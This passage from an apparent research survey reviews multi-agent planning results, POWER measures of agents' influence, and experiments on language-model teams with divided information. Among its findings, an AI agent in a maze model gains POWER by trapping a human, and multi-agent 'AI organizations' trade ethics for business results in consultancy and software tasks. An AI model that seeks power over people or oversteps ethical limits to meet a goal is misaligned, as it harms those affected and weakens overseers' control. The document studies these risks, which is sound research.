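| Tiger | 170.91 | 169.30 | −184.71 and −165.42 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.40 and 308.72 | 308.79 |
| Box pushing | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | 599.97 and 560.16 | 2,352.18 |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | Out of time | 152.52 and 124.73 | 252.63 |

The separate learners do well on the recycling robots problem, where the robots hardly depend on each other. In box pushing, they reach only about a quarter of the sequential planner's score. In the tiger problem, they do little better than a team that always listens, which would score −200.

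The sequential planner also handled larger teams over shorter runs. With seven recycling robots and ten steps, it found a joint policy with a value of 185.50, about twice what the separate learners achieved. The simultaneous planner ran out of time with seven robots even at two steps.

These scores have not been proven optimal, and some are clearly too low. With five agents in the tiger problem, the sequential planner's best policy was worth 3.84 over four steps but −5.43 over eight. The agents could have followed the four-step policy twice, ignoring in the second run what they had heard in the first. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door when the second run starts, this is worth 7.68, so the eight-step result is at least 13 points below the optimum.

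Other planners solve larger problems by exploiting special structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers teams whose actions have no random effects and whose observations contain no random errors. Its planner builds on an older method in which agents take turns improving their policies. For interchangeable agents, Karabulut and Braun cite a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of agents if the agents fall into a small, fixed number of groups.

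### A guarantee of convergence

Sinha and colleagues limit what each agent can remember. An agent chooses its action using the time step, its latest observation and one of a few memory states, which could record, for instance, that the last noise came from the left. The method repeatedly improves each agent's rule for a single step, holding everything else fixed. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the memory.

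The method makes the agents risk-seeking at first and moves each rule only part of the way toward its improved version. In box pushing over 100 steps, the full method scored 2,352.18, while versions missing one or both of these features scored at most 772.

The method provably converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its rule at a single step. This is weaker than a person-by-person optimum, because an agent might still improve the policy by changing its rules at several steps together.

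The tiger problem illustrates the difference. Suppose both agents always listen and remember nothing, which scores −2 per step. If one of them instead opens a door after a single noise, it is right 85% of the time, but the team's expected score for that step falls to −7.5. Storing the noise in memory doesn't help if the agent never acts on it. If the agent changes both what it remembers and how it acts, storing the first noise and opening a door only if the second comes from the same side, it is right 97% of the time when it opens a door, and the expected score rises to about 5.7. The two versions of the method without the partial updates scored exactly −2 per step, the same as a team that only listens.

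The full method can also return a policy much worse than the best one its agents could carry out. On the tiger problem, it found a policy with a value of 15.57 over nine steps. Repeating that policy eleven times and then listening once would give a value of about 169 over 100 steps, with the same two memory states. The method reached only 120.30, so the shortfall comes from the search, not from the agents' limited memory.

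Adding memory helps much more in some problems than in others. In the tiger problem over 100 steps, the score rises from −123.01 with no useful memory to 152.04 with four memory states. In box pushing it rises only from 2,228.57 to 2,421.33, so robots that react to the time and their latest observation already get 92% of the higher score. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a problem's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty.

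The 2,421.33 is also higher than the sequential planner's 2,366.21, so the sequential planner had not found the optimum for box pushing either. Both planning results are far above what separate learners achieved. Over ten steps, the best score that Sinha and colleagues list is 224.28, compared with 189.32 in Seuken and Zilberstein's early runs. Planners have found good joint policies for these tasks despite their worst-case hardness. It is much less safe to assume that separate learners get near the team's optimum.

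### The price of decentralization

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a team loses by not having a central controller, which none of those scores does. It uses systems small enough to compute a near-optimal central solution.

Four agents each maintain one component of a system. A component may be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. Inspections are sometimes wrong. A repair costs between 30 and 90, depending on the component, and the penalty for a system failure is 750. The system works if at least $k$ of the four components work.

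The price of decentralization is the extra cost as a share of the central solution's cost:

$$\Delta=\frac{C_{\text{dec}}-C^*}{C^*}.$$

Bhustali and colleagues trained nine learning methods ten times each. In two of the methods, a single learner sees everything and picks the joint action. In a third, the agents pool their information but choose their actions separately. In the other six, each agent acts only on what it knows about its own component. The percentages below are calculated from the costs of each method's best run.

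| Working components needed | Cost of central solution | Better of two central learners | Pooled information, separate choices | Average of six local methods | Best local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.54 | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.3% | −0.1% |
| 3 | 303.93 | +2.6% | +2.4% | +2.1% | +1.7% |
| 2 | 138.59 | +2.2% | +4.2% | +5.9% | +4.1% |
| 1 | 50.41 | +0.8% | +6.8% | +10.9% | +6.3% |

(The −0.1% is within the margin of error of the simulations. Bhustali and colleagues give an average of 10.3% for the last row because they count the method with pooled information as decentralized too.)

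The loss grows with redundancy. If every component is essential, each agent should maintain its own whatever the others do, but if one is enough, the agents have to settle on which components to maintain. The central solution maintains components 1 and 2 and lets the other two fail. The best local method found a similar plan, in which agents 1 and 2 each repair their component every five steps, at staggered times. They do this without messages or a clock, because each agent's estimate of its component's condition changes on a fixed schedule between repairs.

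Missing information explains less of the loss than one might expect. With $k=1$, agents that pool their information but choose separately do slightly worse than the best local method. The same study also tests a matrix game in which two agents have nothing to observe. They get 11 if both choose the best action, −30 if one of them switches to the second action, and 7 if both choose the second. The two central learners always found the actions that earn 11, while the method with separate choices settled on those that earn 7.

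Some methods also make assumptions that do not suit redundant systems. One such method scores each agent's action separately and adds the scores. Suppose two components have failed and repairing either would prevent a system failure. Each agent's repair prevents that failure half the time, averaged over what its partner might do, so the method selects both repairs even though one is enough.

The six methods give only an upper limit on how much performance a team must lose by decentralizing. One local policy came within 6.3% of the central solution at $k=1$, so the best local policy must be at least that close. A better central policy may also exist, because the solver's approximate lower bound on cost, 43.67, is below the central solution's cost. Every local method also beat the best simple maintenance rule, which cost 39% more than the central solution.

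These are small losses for a team that learns its policies centrally or with shared parameters, and they are not evidence that separating agents would make them incapable. The maintenance tasks do not include an off switch, so they don't test whether the agents would accept shutdown.

### Power in games with a fixed total

To study power, researchers have to vary the agents' goals as well as their policies. Stavrianos did this in 2021 with Bayesian games, in which each player draws a private type, here its goal, before anyone acts. A player's POWER is still measured with the other players' strategies held fixed.

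His main theorem is about constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. For any set of strategies $\sigma$,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma)\;\ge\;\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(\sigma)\big]=c.$$

The inequality holds because a player's best reply is worth at least as much as its current strategy. The two sides are equal only if every player is already playing a best reply, which means the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

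Suppose two players each show heads or tails. One earns 1 if the coins match, and the other earns 1 if they do not. If both always show heads, each could guarantee a win by choosing the right reply, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1.

Total POWER is higher when the players make mistakes, because their opponents can exploit them, and it falls to the fixed total as their play improves. Stavrianos takes this as a sign that power becomes scarcer among opponents as they become more capable.

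In the earlier team example with buttons and handles, by contrast, each robot's power rose when both adapted to their shared goal, because each robot benefits when its partner improves. The constant-sum theorem is therefore no reason to expect teammates to compete for power.

### Two agents in a maze

Real agents' goals are often neither identical nor opposed. In an October 2022 essay, Harris calculated POWER for two agents in a small maze, one representing a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. The human agent learns its best policy first, and the AI agent then learns its best response to that fixed policy. Harris repeated this for many pairs of goals.

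The maze has 31 cells, so there are 961 possible pairs of positions. When the two agents' goals were statistically unrelated, their POWERs were negatively correlated across these pairs. The human had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI was in a dead end. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default," but the result depends partly on how he sampled the goals. Each goal assigns a separate random reward to every pair of human and AI positions, so whenever the AI moves, it changes the rewards available to the human. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and neither agent could block the other, neither one's position would affect the other's POWER.

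In a further experiment, the agents could not occupy the same cell. Agents with short planning horizons became less opposed, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. Agents with long horizons became more opposed. The AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris lengthened the planning horizon.

The opposition weakened as the agents' goals became more alike. When their goals were identical, their POWERs were identical by definition, since agents that always receive the same reward have the same expected reward. They may still have less POWER than a well-planned team would. The human learned its policy without taking the AI's response into account, so the pair has gone through only one round of improvement and may fall short of the best joint policy.

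Harris describes his evidence as anecdotal, and he presents only a few of the hundreds of experiments he ran. Those few show that agents with unrelated goals can end up competing, but not how often this would happen in other environments.

### Limiting one member's hold over another

Li and Dennis (2023) define agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could reduce $i$'s expected return by acting harmfully for one step. To limit how far a team depends on any one member, they train each agent to maximize its task reward minus $\lambda$ times its teammate's power over it, added up over the run. A larger $\lambda$ makes the agents give up more task reward to depend less on each other.

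The penalty applies in every situation, including ones the agents would normally avoid. If it applied only to the starting position, agents would stop protecting themselves as soon as a teammate misbehaved, which is when they most need protection. Li and Dennis also prove that policies exist for which no agent can improve its own balance of reward and power.

One experiment used a simulated kitchen with two cooks. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a private pot, and both can reach a closer one in the middle. The cooks can make nine soups if one of them uses the middle pot, but the other could then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight.

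In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Kitchen and training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, power penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive, power penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

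The penalty lowered the task reward by about 10% in both kitchens. It reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60% in the ordinary kitchen and made a catastrophe almost impossible in the explosive kitchen.

Li and Dennis also tried training each cook with a teammate that occasionally acts harmfully. In the ordinary kitchen, this worked about as well as the penalty. In the explosive kitchen, where the teammate had only a one in 10,000 chance of acting harmfully at each step, most of the danger remained.

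This kind of power is the harm that one member could do to the team's present goal, whereas POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense depends on how many other goals the team could achieve. Two cooks with private pots have less power over each other, but together they can still make almost as many soups. An overseer could use the penalty to protect a team from one faulty member, but it would probably not make the team as a whole less powerful.

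### Measuring the team as a unit

None of these three studies measures the POWER of a whole team whose members see different things. Stavrianos and Harris each measure the POWER of individual players, and the agents in Harris's maze and Li and Dennis's kitchen can see everything. The planning studies limit what each agent sees, but they use one fixed reward per problem, so they cannot show which options a team would prefer across many goals.

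One could combine the two approaches by adding an off switch to the box-pushing grid, drawing many random goals over the final outcomes, and planning for each goal with and without a radio. The average of the best scores would give the team's POWER. Comparing the share of best plans that leave the switch alone with and without a radio would show how communication affects shutdown. With 1,000 goals and three one-hour runs per goal, planning for the team without a radio would take 3,000 core-hours, or 30 hours on 100 cores.

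Planning errors would make the computation exaggerate how much an overseer gains by removing the radio. Planning with a radio is a single-agent problem, which solvers can handle more accurately. Without a radio, the planner may miss good joint policies, as it did for the five agents with the tiger, and the team would seem to have less POWER than it has. Anyone running the computation would need upper bounds on the team's score as well as the best policies found.

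Even exact answers would apply only to small teams whose goals someone has written down. Trained agents may acquire goals that nobody specified, and a language model has far more possible observations than a robot that can see only five kinds of object.

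## Experiments on language-model teams whose information is split

Nobody can compute the best joint policy for a team of language models. But researchers can describe such a team as a Dec-POMDP, train it on a shared reward, and compare a single model that has all the information with teams whose members each have only part of it.

### Contexts as histories, responses as actions

Chen and colleagues use a Dec-POMDP in which contexts are the histories and responses are the actions. They add a vocabulary, a maximum context length and a maximum response length to the usual components. They also divide the state into a part that the system can read and a hidden part, and the reward depends only on the readable part. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a limit of 160 tokens, an agent has about $10^{800}$ possible responses, compared with four actions for a box-pushing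 robot.

No planner could search through such policies, so training adjusts them a little at a time. The training signal comes from the central critic's estimates $V$ before and after each turn:

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the turn and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic's estimate rises from 3 to 5 during a turn that earns no reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The signal is then $0.9\times5-3=1.5$, and training makes both agents' responses more likely. Both agents get the same signal even if only one of them did something useful. Training the agents to predict hidden facts and their partner's next action supplies a second signal.

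Chen and colleagues tested the method on six two-agent tasks. Two are set in Minecraft. In one of these, one agent can harvest only wood and the other only stone and iron, and in the other, the agents build the bridge. Two more tasks require answering questions from sources split between the agents, such as English passages for one and Chinese passages for the other. In the last two, one agent can only inspect a phone or a file system, and the other can only change it.

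| Task | Untrained pair | Trained single agent | Pair trained with an ordinary critic | Pair also trained to predict | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 0% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% | 7 |
| Building a bridge | 0% | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 3 |
| Questions in two languages | 45.0% | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% | 30 |
| Questions from text and tables | 11.3% | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 15 |
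| Phone assistant | 33.3% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% | 15 |
| File system | 53.8% | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% | 13 |

(The question-answering scores give partial credit for answers that nearly match.)

The base model and the channel were the same before and after training, so the improvement came from better policies. Predicting the partner's actions helped most on the bridge task, while predicting hidden facts helped more on the other five. The test sets are very small, and every agent started from the same four-billion-parameter model, so the results are better evidence that training helps than of how much it helps.

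The file-system task comes closest to comparing split and pooled information. A single agent that could both read and write beat the ordinary pair, which had to pass file paths from one agent to the other. The pair trained to predict did better than the single agent, but the single agent had no such training, so this doesn't show that splitting the abilities helps.

### Where the description strains

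An agent in a Dec-POMDP remembers its entire history, but a language model's context holds a limited number of tokens, and the model may overlook part of it. One agent may therefore rely on a fact that everyone once knew but that its partner has since lost or overlooked. The coordinator proof excludes this case because it requires the shared memory to keep every old entry.

Agents often run on the same weights, which limits the joint policies they can follow. Suppose two copies of a model have identical prompts and must go through different doors, one left and one right. Two separately designed policies can do this every time. Copies that follow the same deterministic policy always choose the same door, so they need to randomize, unlike an ordinary Dec-POMDP team. If each copy independently goes left with probability $p$, they choose different doors with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at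 most 1/2. Giving the copies different roles in their prompts removes the problem.

In the standard model, a message is an arbitrary symbol, and the joint policy determines what it means. A message in English already has a meaning, which helps partners who never agreed on a code. However, messages and actions share a limit of 160 or 192 tokens in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and whatever one agent writes takes up room in its partner's context. Communication can therefore reduce what a team achieves even if the reward doesn't penalize messages.

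### Four agents and an evacuation

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) measured the gap with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions modeled on "hidden profile" experiments in social psychology. In one, four agents must decide whether to evacuate a village to West City, across a bridge; East Town, through a tunnel; or North Hill. All four know the same seven facts, which make North Hill look like a poor choice. For example, West City's hotels have supplies ready, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

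Each agent also has one private fact. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. They discuss the options in messages of one or two sentences and then vote.

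Across 15 models, teams with split information averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Random guessing would get 33% on a question with three options. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% for teams and 98.1% for single agents with full information. Gemini 2.5 Flash teams scored 55.0%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, 75 percentage points. Discussion didn't help GPT-5 Nano.

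These numbers don't measure the typical loss from splitting information. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own. They applied this filter before any discussion, so it did not guarantee that discussion would fail. But it selected problems in which the shared facts favor a wrong answer, and the benchmark doesn't measure how common such problems are in ordinary work.

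People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people given all the facts scored 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 teams went from 0.8% to 23.3%, while a single GPT-4.1 agent given all the facts scored 73.3%. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the initial score and the full-information score for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

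### Why private facts stay private

The agents in the evacuation task can exchange enough messages to pool everything they know. Each has eight facts, which it could state in eight one-sentence messages, and the usual discussion lasted 15 rounds. When Li and colleagues extended the discussion to 20 rounds, GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks fell from 23.3% to 13.3%.

Instructions helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Li and colleagues then changed the procedure itself on 18 tasks.

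| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes what has come up so far | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts for two rounds, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the procedure puts all the facts into the opening messages, both models do almost as well as if they had known everything from the start. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents can combine facts once they have them but fail to bring them up. This fits GPT-4.1 well but Flash less well, because a summary of facts already mentioned would not have helped Flash so much if its agents' only problem were failing to mention facts. Flash's 17.3% is also far below its score on the full benchmark, so the sizes of these improvements may not carry over to other tasks.

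The exchange procedure in the third row is probably the most useful in practice. Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong, without being told that the agents' information differs or having to disclose everything it knows.

Disagreement alone improves scores less reliably. Prompting one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others raised the team's score on the three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change lowered the Gemini 2.5 Flash team's score from 88.9% to 30.6%.

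Larger groups need such procedures more. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although Li and colleagues tested the groups of seven on only five tasks.

### Better procedures and stronger models

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a separate controller to manage the discussion. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each answer. The controller uses these reports to measure uncertainty and disagreement, and also tracks whether the latest message added anything new. It then selects whether the next speaker should challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or offer new evidence, and a fixed rule picks the speaker. The simplest version, which uses fixed thresholds, averaged 83% on HiddenBench over 12 models, compared with about 27% for ordinary discussion.

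This controller is more powerful than the coordinator in the equivalence proofs, which has access only to information that all the agents share. The agents' reported probabilities depend on their private facts, so the reports give the controller an extra channel to private information. The system also tests the alternative interventions in separate copies of the discussion, which takes more computation.

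The next table shows how often the group's vote was right for nine of the models.

| Model | Own facts only | After ordinary discussion | All facts, no discussion | Share of the difference recovered by discussion | With the threshold controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.9% | 18.5% | 35.9% | 13% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.2% | 9.2% | 26.7% | 15% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2% | 9.7% | 36.9% | 2% | 73.3% |
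| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 15% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.3% | 26.7% | 77.4% | 22% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 28.2% | 82.6% | 24% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 7.2% | 46.7% | 90.8% | 47% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 9.2% | 38.4% | 90.7% | 36% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% | 40% | 100% |

(The controller's scores correspond to fractions of 45 tasks and the others to fractions of 65, so the columns may not cover exactly the same tasks.)

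Whether the gap shrinks with stronger models depends on how we measure it. In percentage points, it grows from 17 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 54 for the largest, because larger models make much better use of complete information. But discussion recovers a larger share of the possible improvement for the largest model (24%) than for the smallest (13%). The trend is uneven across models. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scores higher than Mistral-24B when given all the facts, but recovers less of the possible improvement through discussion.

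On HiddenBench, changing how the agents discuss the problem improves scores more than using a larger model. After ordinary discussion, Qwen3-8B scores 14.9% and Qwen3-32B scores 28.2%, but Qwen3-8B with the controller scores 91.1%. So the teams do poorly mainly because they make poor use of an adequate communication channel. The exception is the smallest model, which does badly even when it has all the facts.

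Most teams with a controller beat the agents that had all the facts. Pooling information never lowers the best achievable score, but the agents with all the facts voted without discussion and probably fell short of it. In a separate set of travel-planning tasks, teams with split information and ordinary discussion also did better than agents with full information and no discussion (49.8% against 36.6%). The full-information scores are therefore only a rough guide to the centralized optimum, which may be higher.

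### Partners without an agreed code

Agents from different developers may have to work together without agreeing on anything beforehand, a problem known as zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine small games that isolate this problem.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, but a wall between her and Bob keeps him from seeing it. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, which earns 0.5.

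If one designer writes both policies, "light on" can mean "cat" and the team earns 10 every time. But the light could just as well mean "dog," so if Alice and Bob are strangers with no agreed code, a guess based on the light is right half the time and earns 0 on average. Their best plan is for Alice to remove the wall, which earns $10-5=5$. The decentralized optimum is therefore 10, but strangers can expect only 5 with the same one-bit channel.

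Many models scored below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat," while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog," and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of about 75%. In the remaining cases it always turned the light on, so the copies evidently had no shared code despite having the same weights.

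Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of principles to the prompts, instructing agents to avoid any action that works only if the partner happens to follow the same arbitrary convention. The table shows results for pairs of agents running the same model. A "failure" is a run with a very low score, such as 0 or less in the cat-and-dog game.

| Game | Model | Score without principles | Failures | Score with principles | Failures |
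|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 53% | 5.00 | 0% |
| Cat and dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 9% | 5.00 | 0% |
| Similar game, ten rounds | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 4% | 50.00 | 0% |
| Similar game, ten rounds | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 16% | 50.00 | 0% |
| Fragile bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | 14% | −15.86 | 30% |
| Fragile bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | 10% | −13.72 | 10% |

With the principles, the agents solve the one-round game but get less reward in the ten-round version. They could establish a code in the early rounds and use it later, but the principles lead them to take the safe option every time. On the fragile bridge, which collapses if both agents stay on it too long, the principles prevent collapses that would lose a lot of reward, but sometimes each agent waits for the other to go first.

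Models can also draw a code from the wording of a game. In a card game with two equally good conventions, models that each wrote a complete program for both players averaged 9.53 out of 10 when paired with other models' programs. They had matched letters to numbers in order, so A meant 1 and C meant 2. A safe plan would have earned 8. This kind of code is fragile because translating the game can reverse the alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

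Stronger models are not reliably better in the cat-and-dog game. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time with high reasoning effort but never with low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The much smaller Qwen3-14B found the best plan almost every time.

### When one agent has everything

Some developers divide a task among several agents even though one agent could see all the material. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that this can only lose information. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ the messages that agents write after reading $C$. The data-processing inequality then gives

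$$I(Y;C)\ \ge\ I(Y;M),$$

where $I(Y;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the full context settles which is right. An agent that reads only a one-bit summary can be right at most half the time.

A single agent with $C$ can also achieve an error rate at least as low as the team's if it makes perfect use of its context. This follows from the same imitation argument as for faster and slower messages.

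Tran and Kiela tested this with four models on questions that require several facts. They gave the single agent and each team the same limit on thinking tokens. The table shows average accuracy.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Agents with different roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

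With 100 tokens, neither kind of system can do much useful reasoning. On average, the single agent leads by three to four points at 1,000 tokens and is about level with two of the team designs at 10,000. There are exceptions to these averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, debate often does better than the standard single agent on the harder set of questions.

Part of the loss in accuracy happened when agents passed their work to the next agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 questions right as a single agent but wrong as a sequence of agents, and 72 the other way round. In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response.

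### Long contexts and divided evidence

One reply is that the inequality compares the messages with the full context, but real models don't extract everything from a long context. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones or blanks, the sequence of agents did better than the single agent. With milder damage, or with distracting sentences added at the end, the single agent usually did better.

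Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the trade-off between keeping one agent on a long task and handing the work to a new one. A single agent's context grows with every step, which makes errors more likely. A new agent starts with a short context, but its predecessor's summary may leave out something important. They define the loss of a step that fails with probability $\varepsilon$ as $g=-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. If failures are independent, the probability of completing the task without error is $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is the sum of the losses.

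In their illustrative example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The loss per step is $0.002+0.000005c$, where $c$ is the number of tokens in the context. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and each handoff uses a 300-token summary and adds a loss of 0.02. These assumptions give the following chances of an error-free ledger.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
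|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16.2% |

If each handoff added a loss of 0.1 instead, the single agent would still be slightly ahead at 20 transactions. Whether a single agent or a team does better therefore depends on how fast the model's accuracy falls and how much its summaries lose, both of which researchers can measure.

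Anchan and Sen measured both for one model on a real ledger task. They predicted that dividing the work among agents would start to outperform a single agent at ten transactions, and it did outperform one at 20, 50 and 100. The team's success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran no test at ten transactions or fewer, so the crossover point is unconfirmed. A single agent can get the same benefit by periodically replacing its history with a summary, so the result is stronger evidence for short contexts than for teams.

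The other reply is that in some tasks the information is already divided. Li and colleagues give the examples of several specialists diagnosing a patient and of investigators whose evidence about a computer failure is spread over separate logs. No agent starts with $C$, so we cannot use the inequality to choose between one agent and several. A single agent would still need someone to send it all the evidence, and the sender might leave out the same facts that HiddenBench teams leave out. The practical problem in these cases is getting each agent to report what only it knows.

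### What the scores mean for power-seeking

All these experiments measure task success, not power-seeking. None gives the team an off switch or varies its goal to see which options it keeps open. If a harmful plan needs information from several agents, their failure to share it could make the plan less likely to succeed. This protection is weak, because two rounds of structured exchange removed most of the problem on HiddenBench, and developers have good reasons to add such a procedure for ordinary work.

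Poor information sharing could also make a team less likely to stop when it should. Suppose four agents run a chemical plant. The readings they all see look normal, but each agent also has one private reading, and the four private readings together show that the plant must shut down. This is a hidden profile in which the right answer is "stop," and the average HiddenBench team chose the right answer only about 30% of the time.

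## Experiments and observations on the conduct of AI organizations

Shen and colleagues tested whether teams of language models stay within the limits on a goal. They gave the same assignments to a single model and to an "AI organization," in which several copies of that model have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. As mentioned earlier, the organizations behaved worse than single models, but this depended on the model and the task.

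### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the 12 assignments are for a consultancy, and each of these is based on conduct that led a US federal agency to take enforcement action. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers often include low-income households and minority communities who refinance repeatedly or pay late fees. The agents act as managers, specialists and interns who email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal. Another language model grades the proposal for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric comes from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

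In the other two assignments, a project manager divides a programming job among coders, who approve one another's work. One job is to write a news recommender that attracts as many views as possible, using data in which misinformation tends to get more views. Its ethics score falls as it recommends more misinformation. The other is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depends on how many cases the program misses. Both ethics scores can be computed without a judge, but Shen and colleagues designed the jobs so that no program can do best on both measures.

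All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's for two Claude models.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

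With Opus 4.1, organizations were more effective and less ethical than single agents in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, these differences almost vanished in two settings. In the third, the news task, the ethics scores of single agents and organizations rose by the same amount, so the gap between them remained.

Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics either way, and GPT-5-mini organizations often did badly at business because their agents failed to send emails in the right format. All the models in the study date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

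### How divided work can lose a limit

Agents that work on narrow sub-problems can overlook a limit. Suppose one agent chooses which customers a bank advertises to and another sets the loan terms. Advertising to people who struggle with money adds 3 to revenue, and so do high late fees. The bank would accept either alone, but together they cause harm that the bank counts as −10. Each cell below gives the revenue, followed by the score after including any harm.

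| | Ordinary fees | High late fees |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise to everyone | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Advertise to people who struggle with money | 3 / 3 | 6 / −4 |

If each agent's instructions mention only revenue, both agents choose the profitable option, and the team earns the highest possible revenue but gets the worst overall score. A single agent that knew about the harm would choose only one of the profitable options and score 3. The team still pursues its goal when the work is divided, because each agent's task serves that goal. But neither agent considers the combination of choices that the limit applies to, so dividing information does not necessarily make a team safer.

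The team could have avoided this failure if someone had designed both policies together and let only one agent choose its profitable option. The team would then have scored 3 without sending a message. In a Dec-POMDP, the shared reward would include the harm, so the best joint policy would avoid it, but the two agents in the example work from an incomplete version of that reward.

Some of Shen and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards, such as filters for sensational keywords, while 37 of 50 organizations relied on a language model alone. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents working on financial projections or web searches did not consider them.

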